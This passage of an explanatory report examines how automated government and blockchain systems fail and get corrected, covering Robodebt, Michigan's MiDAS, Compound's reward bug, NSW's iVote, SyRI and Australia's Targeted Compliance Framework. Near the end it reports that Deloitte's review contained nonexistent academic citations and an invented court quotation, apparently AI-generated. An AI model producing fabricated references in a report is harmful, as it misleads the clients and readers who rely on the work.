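The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. By then the department had carried out 220,439 reviews. It later started 928,751 more, so about four-fifths of the reviews came after the warnings were clear.

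### Courts, settlements and new rules

In 2019, two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The department couldn't skip these hearings or keep them private. In September, the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaging and conceded Amato's case. It later cancelled all the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected.

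| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unlawful debts, July 2015 to November 2019 | A$1.73 billion |
| Repayments agreed in November 2020 | A$751 million |
| Payments to claimants under the first settlement, made in 2022 | About A$112 million |
| Compensation under the second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026 | A$475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | Up to A$73.5 million |

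The first figure comes from Mortgage Business, which reports that the debts affected more than 400,000 people. The repayment figures come from The Conversation, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the settlement payments and costs. News reports, such as SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*, often describe the 2020 agreement as an A$1.8 billion payout. That sum seems to include debts the government cancelled before anyone paid them, since A$1.73 billion plus A$112 million is A$1.84 billion.

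The second settlement followed an appeal in September 2024, which relied on what the Royal Commission had uncovered. About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to SBS, so the average payment would be A$3,800. Anyone who missed the final deadline in May 2026 gets nothing from this settlement. Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the payments, expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

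The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared four other people. The two officials' key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial, so the commission didn't refer either of them to prosecutors.

The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The most relevant changes concern the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic errors in its cases. The tribunal must publish decisions that the president considers legally significant, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can issue guidance decisions, which most members must consider in similar cases. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body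 that can investigate systemic problems.

Kyrou, who headed both tribunals, thinks these rules would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. He has an interest in the new system's success, but the rules do address what went wrong with Carney's ruling. He admits that a department could try to avoid a guidance decision by offering to settle the case.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. It handled unemployment benefit claims from October 2013, and until August 2015 it could decide some cases without human involvement. It also reopened cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology.

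The federal appeals court decision *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes how MiDAS worked, according to people who sued. The system looked for discrepancies between a claimant's file and information from sources such as her employers. It then sent a questionnaire to her online account with the agency, which she might not have opened since finding a new job. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system could find that she had committed fraud. The claimants also alleged that it sometimes spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did.

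Michigan Public (2016) reports that people had 30 days to contest a finding, and the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. The state auditor found the agency had failed to notify many people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

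Of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged, the state reviewed 22,427 and found that 20,965 of those were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS applies only to these reviewed cases, which the computer had decided on its own. About 28,000 other cases had some human involvement and a lower error rate, which Government Technology still calls significant.

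The rate also measures wrong findings of fraud, which can include cases where someone was overpaid because of an honest mistake. In a progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said that it made only 5% of its reversals because there had been no overpayment. It owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases, partly because it had never collected many of the penalties.

In August 2017, the agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 fraud cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or about 70 percent, and said it would refund US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). In these cases, the lack of an appeal was not good evidence that the fraud finding was correct.

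### What overturned appeals can show

An overturn rate is the share of appeals in which the reviewer changes the decision. It isn't the system's error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. The table compares two invented schemes in which reviewers are always right.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 80 | 30 |
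| Appeals against correct decisions | 20 | 270 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 10% |

In scheme A, errors stop people's payments altogether, so the victims notice. In scheme B, the program takes a few euros too much from almost a third of claimants, and most appeals come from people who were correctly refused. Scheme B has the lower overturn rate but makes 30 times as many errors.

A high overturn rate is still a warning sign, because each successful appeal may have exposed a systemic error. Of the about 545 Australian decisions that took a position on income averaging, 79% questioned it. In Michigan, only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. Open Minds treats this as a 92% error rate, which doesn't follow from the appealed cases alone, but the state's reviews later confirmed that the problem was enormous.

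An agency can have a low rate of successful appeals even when many of its decisions are wrong. It may concede its weakest cases before the hearing, so they never enter the statistics. A reviewer may check only whether staff followed the agency's own rule. In Mia's case, the reviewer would confirm that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 and uphold the debt. To estimate the real error rate, the agency needs to recheck a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

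### Making reports more useful

Mia, like the tenant, could have spotted the mistake if her letter had shown the calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments say on their websites when they automate decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. It also recommended giving people a clear way to seek a review and letting independent experts examine the rules. Putting the calculation in each person's letter would help even more, because few people will look for a general explanation online.

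Agencies can group complaints by the rule that produced the decision. For example, staff could record that the program averaged a person's income, rather than filing the complaint with thousands of others under "debt enquiry". An analyst could then find every dispute about averaging and count how many the department lost. If the department published those counts, along with the number of cases it conceded, outsiders could look for patterns too.

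Staff may spot a systemic error before anyone affected does, because they see many cases. Taylor had to send her warning to the person whose statement she was contradicting, and she stressed that she had only ever raised concerns internally. Such employees need a second route, to an ombudsman or audit office, with legal protection against dismissal. Some who use it will misunderstand the rules or have a grudge against their manager, so the office should test each claim on actual cases before acting on it.

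### Errors between two offices

In Mia's case, the tax office had the right total for the year, and she had reported the right income for each fortnight. The error arose when the department used the yearly figure to assess her fortnightly income. An audit of the tax office alone wouldn't have found it.

*Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on interviews with 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use one institution's records at another. One man's grandmother had received an old-age allowance for years. When the government moved payments to mobile banking, her record was missing from the online system, and the details on her identity card and phone account didn't match. Her payments stopped for months while officials kept promising a correction. Another family's area was transferred to a different local authority. The new authority accepted that their old tax receipts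 were genuine but had never received the matching records, and the old authority no longer had the power to update them.

A complaint about such a fault can go back and forth between two offices that have each followed their own rules. Many people therefore work around the fault by repeating medical tests, collecting extra certificates or, according to 14 of the interviews, paying an official or a middleman. Rahman and colleagues call this "data patching". It may solve one person's problem, but it leaves the fault in place for the next person, and the successful application can hide the error just as an unappealed debt can.

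The study doesn't show how common these failures are, because the researchers sought out people who had experienced them and didn't interview officials from all the institutions involved. But the review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) found that audits of AI systems also have a gap, because they don't yet systematically address faults that arise where systems join.

Rahman and colleagues propose that auditors seek out the people affected instead of waiting for complaints. The auditors would compare both institutions' records with each person's own account, and a designated authority would have the power to repair the connection. Nobody has tried the full proposal. In Mia's case, auditors would compare the tax office's figure of A$26,000 and the department's figure of A$1,000 a fortnight with her payslips, which stop halfway through the year.

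## Powers to delay, pause or annul

An operator may need weeks or months to repair a systemic error after finding it, and its system can keep making wrong decisions in the meantime. Four powers can limit the harm. A waiting period holds back a decision, or a new version of a program, before it takes effect. A pause stops a system that is already running. A manual fallback has people do the system's work while it is stopped. Annulment cancels a result afterwards.

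The agency that runs the invented housing supplement might adopt rules like these:

| Power | Who may use it | On what evidence | For how long | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Nobody has to; it applies to every new version of the program | None | 14 days | Outside testers, who try the new version on sample claims |
| Pause | The duty manager or the ombudsman | Several awards that are wrong in the same way | 3 days, unless a senior official extends it | The audit office, from a published report |
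| Manual fallback | The duty manager | The same as for the pause | Until the program passes its tests | The audit office, which rechecks a sample of the caseworkers' awards |
| Annulment | A tribunal or court | Proof that the program broke the law | Permanently | A higher court |

Pausing a system can also do harm. If the agency switched the program off altogether, tenants who now receive €100 too little would receive nothing. It would do better to send claims that involve child maintenance to caseworkers and let the program handle the rest. Pausing is safer when a system takes something away from people, as with the welfare penalties that Australia has paused. Election officials have a fallback, because an unsuccessful audit is followed by a full hand count.

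### When software carries out a vote

An official usually handles the result of a vote before it takes effect, and can notice if something is wrong. Blockchain governance often has no such official. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, and it can also store programs, called smart contracts, that control money directly. Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, lets holders of its COMP tokens vote on changes to its smart contracts.

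In these votes, each token counts once, so someone with 100,000 tokens has as much say as 100,000 people with one token each. Most blockchain communities also weight votes by holdings.

A proposal on Compound contains the finished code. In 2021, token holders had two days to review it and three days to vote, and approved code then waited two days in a "timelock", according to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug*. After that, it could run on the blockchain without anyone's permission. Blockworks explains that these steps were meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, and to remove the company that built Compound from its leading role in decisions.

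Compound rewards its lenders and borrowers with COMP tokens, which it used to split equally between the two groups. Proposal 62 was supposed to let token holders set a separate rate for each group. Several community members vetted the code, according to Tally. The proposal passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021 (Compound, 2021).

The new code paid some users far too much. CryptoSlate's *How the tiniest of errors resulted in an $80 million loss* quotes an explanation that the programmer had typed ">" instead of ">=" in two places. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each market has a counter that starts at 100 and rises as the market pays rewards. A user's reward is her holding multiplied by the difference between the market's counter and her own. When she joins a market whose counter is still at 100, the program should set her counter to 100 too, so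 that her reward starts at zero. The faulty code did this only if the market's counter was greater than 100, so her counter stayed at 0. With a holding of 5, she could claim 5 × (100 − 0) = 500 tokens.

A test at exactly the starting value would have exposed the mistake, just as a claim with wages of exactly €1,000 tests where the housing reduction begins.

On the first day, users claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. People initially thought the loss could not exceed the 280,000 tokens in the faulty contract, but ForkLog reports that somebody moved more tokens into it in early October. By 14 October, Compound counted about 163,000 tokens that users had wrongly claimed and returned, about 200,000 still missing, and 130,000 that users could have claimed but that had stayed in the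 contract. These add up to almost half a million tokens, far more than the first estimate.

Community members discovered the bug quickly, and within hours one of them had written Proposal 63, which would have temporarily switched off the rewards. But an emergency stop had to follow the same timetable as any other change, which took at least seven days. Token holders backed the proposal by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221. Its author then cancelled it because it would have broken other companies' services that relied on claiming COMP. Proposal 64, which patched the bug without that side effect, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty code did.

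Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, rejected the suggestion that decentralisation was to blame. He has a point about the bug, since a company's programmers could have made the same typing mistake, but a company could have stopped the payments that evening.

Compound also couldn't easily undo the payments. Proposal 65, open for voting in mid-October, would reduce the balances of users who hadn't yet claimed their excess tokens. For those who had, it would only record what they owed, and Compound could do little more than urge them to return the tokens.

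### Emergency councils

Reviewers missed the bug during Compound's waiting period, which then delayed the repair. The waiting period is still needed, because without it someone who bought or borrowed enough tokens could pass a harmful change before anyone else reacted. A community can keep the delay for changes to its software while allowing the software to be stopped quickly. One participant in Compound's forum proposed a mechanism that would let the community reverse a flawed proposal.

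Other communities have given emergency powers to a small council. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, adopted a constitution in 2023 that lets nine of the twelve members of its Security Council change the software in a security emergency without a vote. They must publicly explain their action afterwards.

Critics object that such a council can override the voters. Nine people could call an unwelcome proposal an emergency and block it, and a report published afterwards wouldn't restore the vote. Token holders can replace the members at the next election, but by then the decision may be hard to reverse. The objection is weaker where a few large holders would have decided the vote anyway, although a small group then decides under either arrangement.

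Much of the objection would be answered if a council could stop payments for ten days but could not change any code, and if the pause ended automatically unless token holders extended it. Ten days would have been just long enough for Compound's repair. The council would still have had to decide whether stopping payments was worth breaking other services, the concern that made Proposal 63's author change his mind, so it would have needed to know about those services in advance.

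### Letting residents stop a city's software

Cities also use software that acts continuously, for example to time traffic lights or to decide which homes lose power in a shortage. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, but it leaves open when anyone outside the operator may do so. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes three levels of authority:

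| Who may pause the system | On what evidence | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| The duty engineer | An immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| A designated municipal controller | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality has crossed an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| A standing civic board that includes community representatives | The harm is serious, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

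One of the measures compares how badly a shortage hits different groups:

*D* = (share of demand that the protected group loses) / (share of demand that everyone else loses).

If homes with medical equipment lose 6% of the electricity they need while other homes lose 3%, *D* is 2. Mushkani suggests starting with a threshold of 1.2, which each city would adjust after public deliberation. An engineer facing immediate danger could act before the evidence was complete.

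The city would have to test a fallback for each system before using it. In a power shortage, the fallback would rotate the cuts between neighbourhoods and spare clinics and lifts. Traffic lights would return to a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle. Every override would require a public notice, a log and a report afterwards, and the civic board would publish annual statistics.

The name "right to override" overstates the power residents would have, because anyone could file a request but the municipal controller or the board would decide. That may be wise, since a group of drivers could otherwise keep switching off a system that favours pedestrians. Mushkani acknowledges that the design must guard against such strategic use.

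Mushkani tested the idea only in simulations with synthetic data and reports no trial in a real city. City officials and community organisations helped to choose the measures and rehearsed the procedure in tabletop exercises, but did not endorse the thresholds. The simulations gave these results:

| System | Without an override | With an override | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts | *D* = 5.61 | *D* = 0.69 | No change in total cuts, but other homes lose more |
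| Traffic lights | Median pedestrian wait of 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | 6 seconds more average delay for vehicles |
| Heating in a community centre | Two uncomfortable hours for older visitors | None | 77 kWh more energy, about 1% |

These results show that the fallbacks could protect the intended groups with modest drawbacks, under the conditions Mushkani chose. The simulated power system's cost formula put the protected group at a disadvantage from the start, so a large improvement was almost guaranteed. The simulations also left out the hardest part of the proposal. In the power and traffic cases, the software switched to the fallback when a measure crossed its threshold, so nobody had to convene a board, weigh disputed evidence or persuade an engineer to comply. A city could begin with a trial on a few traffic lights, where a wrong decision would delay people by seconds.

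### The votes missing in New South Wales

When a system fails on election day, a pause may not help, because voting has to end that evening. In December 2021, New South Wales let people vote online in local elections for the first time, through the iVote system. The NSW Electoral Commission's *Technology assisted voting* (2023) reports that 652,983 people used it, about three times as many as expected. Others had applied in time but never received the credentials needed to vote.

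*iVote, the 2021 NSW Government Elections and the Future of Internet Voting* (Miragliotta and Murray, 2022) attributes the failure to heavy demand. The commission's review attributes it to an unidentified technical error, and says that tests had suggested the system could cope with more voters than expected. An estimated 35,000 to 45,000 people had already experienced iVote problems in the 2019 state election, and a review before the 2021 elections found a risk of malfunction because the system had received no major new investment since then.

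Polling places served as a manual fallback. Of the people who didn't get their credentials, 56% voted another way. But the state had opened iVote to anyone who would be outside their council area on election day, and many of those people couldn't easily get to a local polling place when iVote failed.

The commission then had to work out whether the missing votes could have changed who won. The NSW Electoral Commission's *iVote system performance issue* (2021) describes the method. In Kempsey, where 34 people had been unable to vote, analysts drew 34 ballots at random from the 1,790 iVotes received there, added them to the real ballots and repeated the count. They did this 1,000 times for each contest and recorded how often different candidates won.

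| Contest | Valid ballots | Missing votes | Closest exclusion of a candidate | Simulations with a different result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempsey | 16,204 | 34 | 1 vote | 61.0% |
| Singleton | 12,745 | 55 | 3 votes | 43.2% |
| Shellharbour, Ward A | 13,138 | 54 | 4 votes | 7.0% |
| Kiama | 15,016 | 57 | 1 vote | 0.3% |
| Blacktown, Ward 1 | 44,012 | 611 | 4 votes | 0% |

The number of missing votes was a poor guide to whether they changed the result. In Blacktown, 611 missing votes never changed it, but in Kempsey 34 changed it more often than not. If the analysts' assumptions were right, Kempsey had probably elected the wrong council.

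The method treated the missing voters as a random sample of iVote users, although people who apply at the last minute may vote differently. Vanessa Teague and Andrew Conway, two researchers who had previously found faults in election software, called the analysis unconvincing. InnovationAus' *Tech glitch compromised NSW council elections* reports that they thought up to 39 of the 122 council results could be questioned. They objected, among other things, that the commission counted only people who managed to register for iVote and assumed that the iVotes it received were accurate.

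### Why the court voided three elections

The electoral commissioner couldn't annul the results himself. In January 2022 he asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on the elections in Kempsey, Singleton and Shellharbour's Ward A, and in March the court found all three invalid.

The judge used a simpler test than the commission's simulations. He compared the number of missing votes with the margin each time the count excluded a candidate. An example from the commission shows why an early exclusion can matter. Five candidates for mayor, A to E, have 10, 12, 12, 10 and 9 votes. E drops out first, then D, and all their votes pass to A, who wins with 29. With one more vote for E, A, D and E would be tied for last place, and A might be eliminated by lot.

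In all three contests, the missing votes outnumbered at least one such margin. This was enough for the judge to believe that voters might have been prevented from electing the candidate they preferred. The test is easy to apply and needs no assumptions about how people would have voted, but a great many elections would meet it. On the commission's figures, Kiama would also have met it, with 57 missing votes and a margin of one, although its result changed in only 3 of 1,000 simulations. The court didn't have to rule on Kiama because the commissioner hadn't asked it to.

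The judge did not accept the cost and trouble of new elections as a reason to let the results stand. He also could not reopen only the closest seat, because under proportional representation the votes that elect one councillor also affect who wins the other seats. In April the court declared the three elections void with effect from 3 May, and people voted again on 30 July, almost eight months after the original elections. The case involved 22 councillors who had done nothing wrong. The commission agreed to pay their ordinary legal costs, but some complained that the proceedings had harmed their reputations, and some said they might not be able to stand again.

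The commission did not use iVote in the 2023 state election. Its review that November recommended keeping paper as the main way to vote and offering internet voting only to people who are blind or have low vision, from 2027 at the earliest. Internet voting would depend on funding, new legislation and a secure system. In January 2024 the commission asked companies whether they could supply such a system for up to 4,000 voters (Starc, 2024, *NSW Electoral Commission tests market for internet voting solution*).

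The commission also proposed a law that would let some election results stand even if electronic voting had failed, for example because officials couldn't count votes already cast. It argued that rerunning a whole election would be expensive and could damage public trust. With so few users, the risk to any one result would be small, but the commission admitted that a single missing vote could matter in a very close contest. Blind Citizens Australia, an advocacy group, supported the idea but noted that blind voters might feel that the state could disregard their votes.

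That concern is reasonable, especially since the commission would be protecting results from failures of its own systems. A backup voting method that works on election day would protect these voters better. The state already offers one, telephone voting. In 2023, 830 people who were blind or had low vision used it, though they had to tell an operator whom they were voting for.

### When the law itself is at fault

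In the iVote case, the law authorising the system was valid but the system failed to deliver what it promised. In the Dutch case about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), the law itself was invalid. The government used SyRI to combine data from different agencies and look for signs of fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). It found that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The claimants therefore didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged any particular person, which would have been difficult while the government kept the risk models secret.

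OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* says the court declared the SyRI legislation non-binding, while the American Society of International Law (ASIL) says the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI. The practical difference is small, because the government needed that legislation to use the system lawfully.

SyRI could have followed its legislation perfectly and still been unlawful, because the legislation itself was at fault. The ruling was therefore broader than the one in New South Wales, where the court voided three elections but left the law on internet voting in place. But the court in the SyRI case did not identify the people the system had already flagged, or establish whether any had lost money as a result.

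## Whether findings lead to correction

Stopping a system, as the Dutch court did with SyRI, is only part of correcting it. A complete response to a finding consists of five separate events:

1. The operator acknowledges the finding.
2. The harmful output stops.
3. The operator repairs the cause.
4. Someone independent of the operator tests the repair.
5. The people harmed get a remedy, such as a corrected decision, repayment or compensation.

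Accepting a recommendation is only the first step in correcting an error. Suppose the housing agency writes to an auditor that it agrees child maintenance is not income. The letter doesn't change the program, so the next month the tenant still gets €100 instead of €200. If the agency then sends her claim to a caseworker, she gets the right amount, but the faulty rule is still in the code. Removing it may break another rule, so someone has to test the new version. Even if the new version works, the agency still owes her €100 for each month she was underpaid since March.

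Two delays determine how much an operator owes for a fault. The detection delay runs from the start of the fault until the operator learns of it, and the correction delay runs from then until the harmful output stops. If an agency's system starts underpaying a woman by €100 a month in March, and the agency learns of the fault in September and stops underpaying her in January, the delays are six and four months, and she loses €1,000. The agency may have an excuse for the first €600, but it knew about the fault while she was losing the other €400.

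### One word in a welfare law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how far apart the five events can be. Since July 2018, it has penalised people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, don't apply for enough jobs or fail to meet other "mutual obligations". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is in charge of the rules, and Services Australia pays the benefits and applies the penalties. Largely automated software connects the two agencies.

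According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), someone who fails an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether she is capable of meeting her obligations. If she is, she enters the "Penalty Zone", where her first failure costs her one week's payment and her second costs two. A third cancels her payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again. The main benefit usually paid between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight in 2025, which was already below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult.

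Before April 2022, the law required the department to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. An official at Services Australia decided whether the person had an excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure and the software immediately cancelled the payment.

On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officials now also had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response to the person's failure. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But the software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure, and officials never made that decision.

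DEWR's staff believed that the new wording would only support what the agencies already did. The policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment required. Services Australia came closest to catching the mistake. In April 2021, it asked about the removal of "must" and said that a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it didn't expect any changes to policy or processes, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns from Services Australia.

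Both agencies had quality checks, but these missed the fault. DEWR tested new versions of the software against its "business rules", a specification that was out of date. Services Australia had a system for spotting decisions that the legislation didn't support, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. A single test case based on the amended statute would have exposed the fault. In this test, a person has a third failure and no reasonable excuse, but an official decides that cancellation would be excessive. Under the statute her payment should continue, but the software would have cancelled it.

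### Seventeen months, then almost ten

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | "May" replaces "must", but the software keeps cancelling payments automatically |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses these cancellations without a public announcement |
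| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations under another provision, section 42AM |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | DEWR's secretary, the official who heads it, tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |
| March to July 2025 | DEWR pauses three more kinds of penalty |
| August 2025 | The Ombudsman's first report appears, then Deloitte's review of the software |
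| 9 December 2025 | The Ombudsman's second report appears |
| 26 October 2026 | Two kinds of penalty restart |

The detection delay was therefore 17 months and the correction delay almost 10. In those 27 months, the agencies made 985 unlawful decisions to cancel the payments of 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using the employment service. If the cancellations were spread evenly over that period, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning.

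DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on the problem, and the final advice arrived two months after the pause. The Ombudsman did not decide whether the department should have acted in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but he thought it knew enough to stop "without delay" once it had the draft advice in March 2024. He concluded that by waiting, the department had passed the risk to job seekers. A pause would have done the department little harm if the advice had turned out to be wrong, because it could have applied the penalties later, while the hardship of four weeks without income can't be undone.

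A further 45 people received automated cancellations after the secretary had decided to pause them. These came under section 42AM, which covers people who don't get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks of being told to. Evidently, when the person in charge decides to stop a large automated system, someone has to check afterwards that it has stopped. In October 2025, DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* listed among its urgent actions better checks that the agencies were upholding the pauses.

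An operator's own account can omit a delay in correction. When DEWR first mentioned the pause publicly, in a November 2024 data release, it wrote that cancellations had appeared to be incorrect in July 2024 and that it had "immediately stopped" them. By that account, there was no delay. The Ombudsman could date the start of the delay to September 2023 because he had access to the department's records of when it heard from its lawyers.

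DEWR also found ordinary programming errors in the same software. The next table calculates the delays from the dates in the Ombudsman's timeline.

| Fault | People affected | Detection delay | Correction delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stayed in the Penalty Zone too long | 1,165, together with the next fault | 21 months | About 40 months |
| The same happened again after policy changes in December 2020 | | 6 months | About 26 months |
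| The repair of the first two faults kept some people in the Penalty Zone after DEWR had removed a demerit | 73 | About 5 months | 2 months |
| People entered the Penalty Zone before their assessment was complete | 88 | 70 months | 1 month |

DEWR's IT staff found the first error in April 2020, but the department's checks on the program didn't reveal that the error was causing wrong penalties until July 2023. It was fixed within about two months of that discovery. Until then, apparently only people who couldn't see the error's effect on anyone's income knew about it. The later errors took one or two months to fix, so the software itself didn't cause the delay.

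The third fault arose when DEWR fixed two errors and the fixes wrongly imposed 99 new penalties. It is the best argument for treating the testing of a repair as a separate event.

### A review with invented references

In December 2024, DEWR hired Deloitte to examine whether the software followed the department's policy and business rules. Deloitte finished in June 2025 and could not assure DEWR that it did. According to the Ombudsman's summary of the review, the system had become increasingly unstable, its logic didn't match the policy or the intent of the legislation, and design flaws had already harmed job seekers.

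The review then needed correcting too. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, pointed out that it cited academic papers that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) called the errors apparently AI-generated and reported that Deloitte would refund part of its A$440,000 fee. Deloitte (2025) admitted in its letter of apology to the department that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

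DEWR published a corrected report on 3 October 2025. It replaced that report with another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). In the corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte maintains that the changes don't affect its findings or recommendations.

That is plausible for the main finding. A made-up citation doesn't alter what Deloitte's staff saw in the software, and the Ombudsman had reached a similar conclusion about the cancellations from the agencies' own documents and answers. Claims that rest on Deloitte's word alone, such as those about how unstable the software is, are harder to judge because few outsiders can inspect it. Readers have to trust that the firm was careful. The references were the one part of its work that any reader could check, and it took someone outside both the department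 and the firm to check them.

### Repaying the people who lost income

By 1 December 2025, DEWR had reviewed the cancellations of all 964 people and recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, totalling A$936,125. With Services Australia's help, it had paid 604 people. The average recommendation was about A$1,438, close to four weeks of the main benefit at its lower 2025 rate. The money therefore probably replaced the missing payments but covered little of the resulting losses, such as a late fee or a lost tenancy.

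The Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted more had to find old documents to prove their losses, although the agency had made the mistake. Only 54 of the people for whom DEWR did not recommend compensation had sent more information for a second review. He recommended that the department explain its error plainly, consider non-economic as well as financial losses, and help people give details before deciding how much to pay them.

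On the day the report came out, DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. A week later, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced funding for a new round of compensation. The department would focus on the people most likely to have suffered, considering whether they had found a job, earned too much to qualify or received another payment at the time. It planned to send invitations to claim in batches from October 2026. People without an invitation can also apply, for both financial and non-financial losses.

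The new approach addresses some of the Ombudsman's criticisms, but people still have to claim. Many who lost money won't, for the same reasons that they don't appeal. DEWR has a fair argument against paying everyone automatically, since some people had already started work and no longer qualified. It could still pay the missed four weeks without a claim wherever its records show that someone had no other income, and keep the claims process for larger losses. The Ombudsman suggested considering large-scale remedies of this kind in the first report.

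The number of people owed money may also be far larger than 964. Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, estimates that the agencies illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. The Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations under section 42AM but did not investigate them in detail.

In October 2025, DEWR replied that it had contacted people in this group up to four times over about four weeks before cancelling anything. It added that a large majority of those who didn't get back in touch reported having a job three months later, so many may have lost nothing. But people who had found work by then could still have needed the money in the meantime, and what they did after a cancellation doesn't affect whether it was lawful. If the advocates' estimate is right, then even if 80% of these people no longer needed the money, 62,000 others did, which is 64 times the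 number in the Ombudsman's reports.

### The restart

The pauses stopped cancellations, but the software and the private employment services could still suspend people's payments. In August 2025, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said hundreds of thousands of people were having their payments suspended every quarter. Headlines such as Michael West Media's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* (2026) are therefore too reassuring.

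In August 2026, DEWR's new secretary, Simon Duggan, announced a date for restarting two kinds of penalty. His *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* made the restart conditional on successful testing of the software, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. On 26 October, the department resumed cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for people who refuse a suitable job. The cancellations that the Ombudsman had found unlawful were still on hold at the end of October, and DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* gives early 2027 as the expected date for everything that remains.

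The department argues that it should restart the penalties because it has to administer the law Parliament enacted. This is a serious point. The penalties are part of the mandate, so an agency that suspended them indefinitely would also be departing from a democratic decision, even if many people were better off.

Five organisations on the department's reference group objected a week before the restart. In a joint statement published by the Antipoverty Centre (2026) in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, they call on the government to abolish the framework and compensate everyone affected. Whether such penalties should exist is a question for Parliament, but the groups also raise complaints that would matter just as much to someone who supports the penalties. They say that DEWR hasn't adequately shown that its new processes are lawful, that it has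 left their questions unanswered, and that people routinely wait more than three hours on the helpline to contest an unfair penalty.

The sharpest disagreement concerns human involvement. In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says the resumed rules allow cancellation without human oversight. DEWR had said in December 2025 that once it brought in human decision-makers, they would consider each person's circumstances before "any decision to reduce or cancel" a payment. By August 2026, Duggan described a commitment to human involvement "where required by law", and discussed it in relation to the provisions that were still on hold. The later wording allows automatic cancellation under section 42AM if the department believes the section requires no human judgement. That may be a correct reading of the law, but the commitment is narrower than what job seekers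 could have expected from the December statement. To judge the department's position, outsiders would need its legal reasoning and test results.

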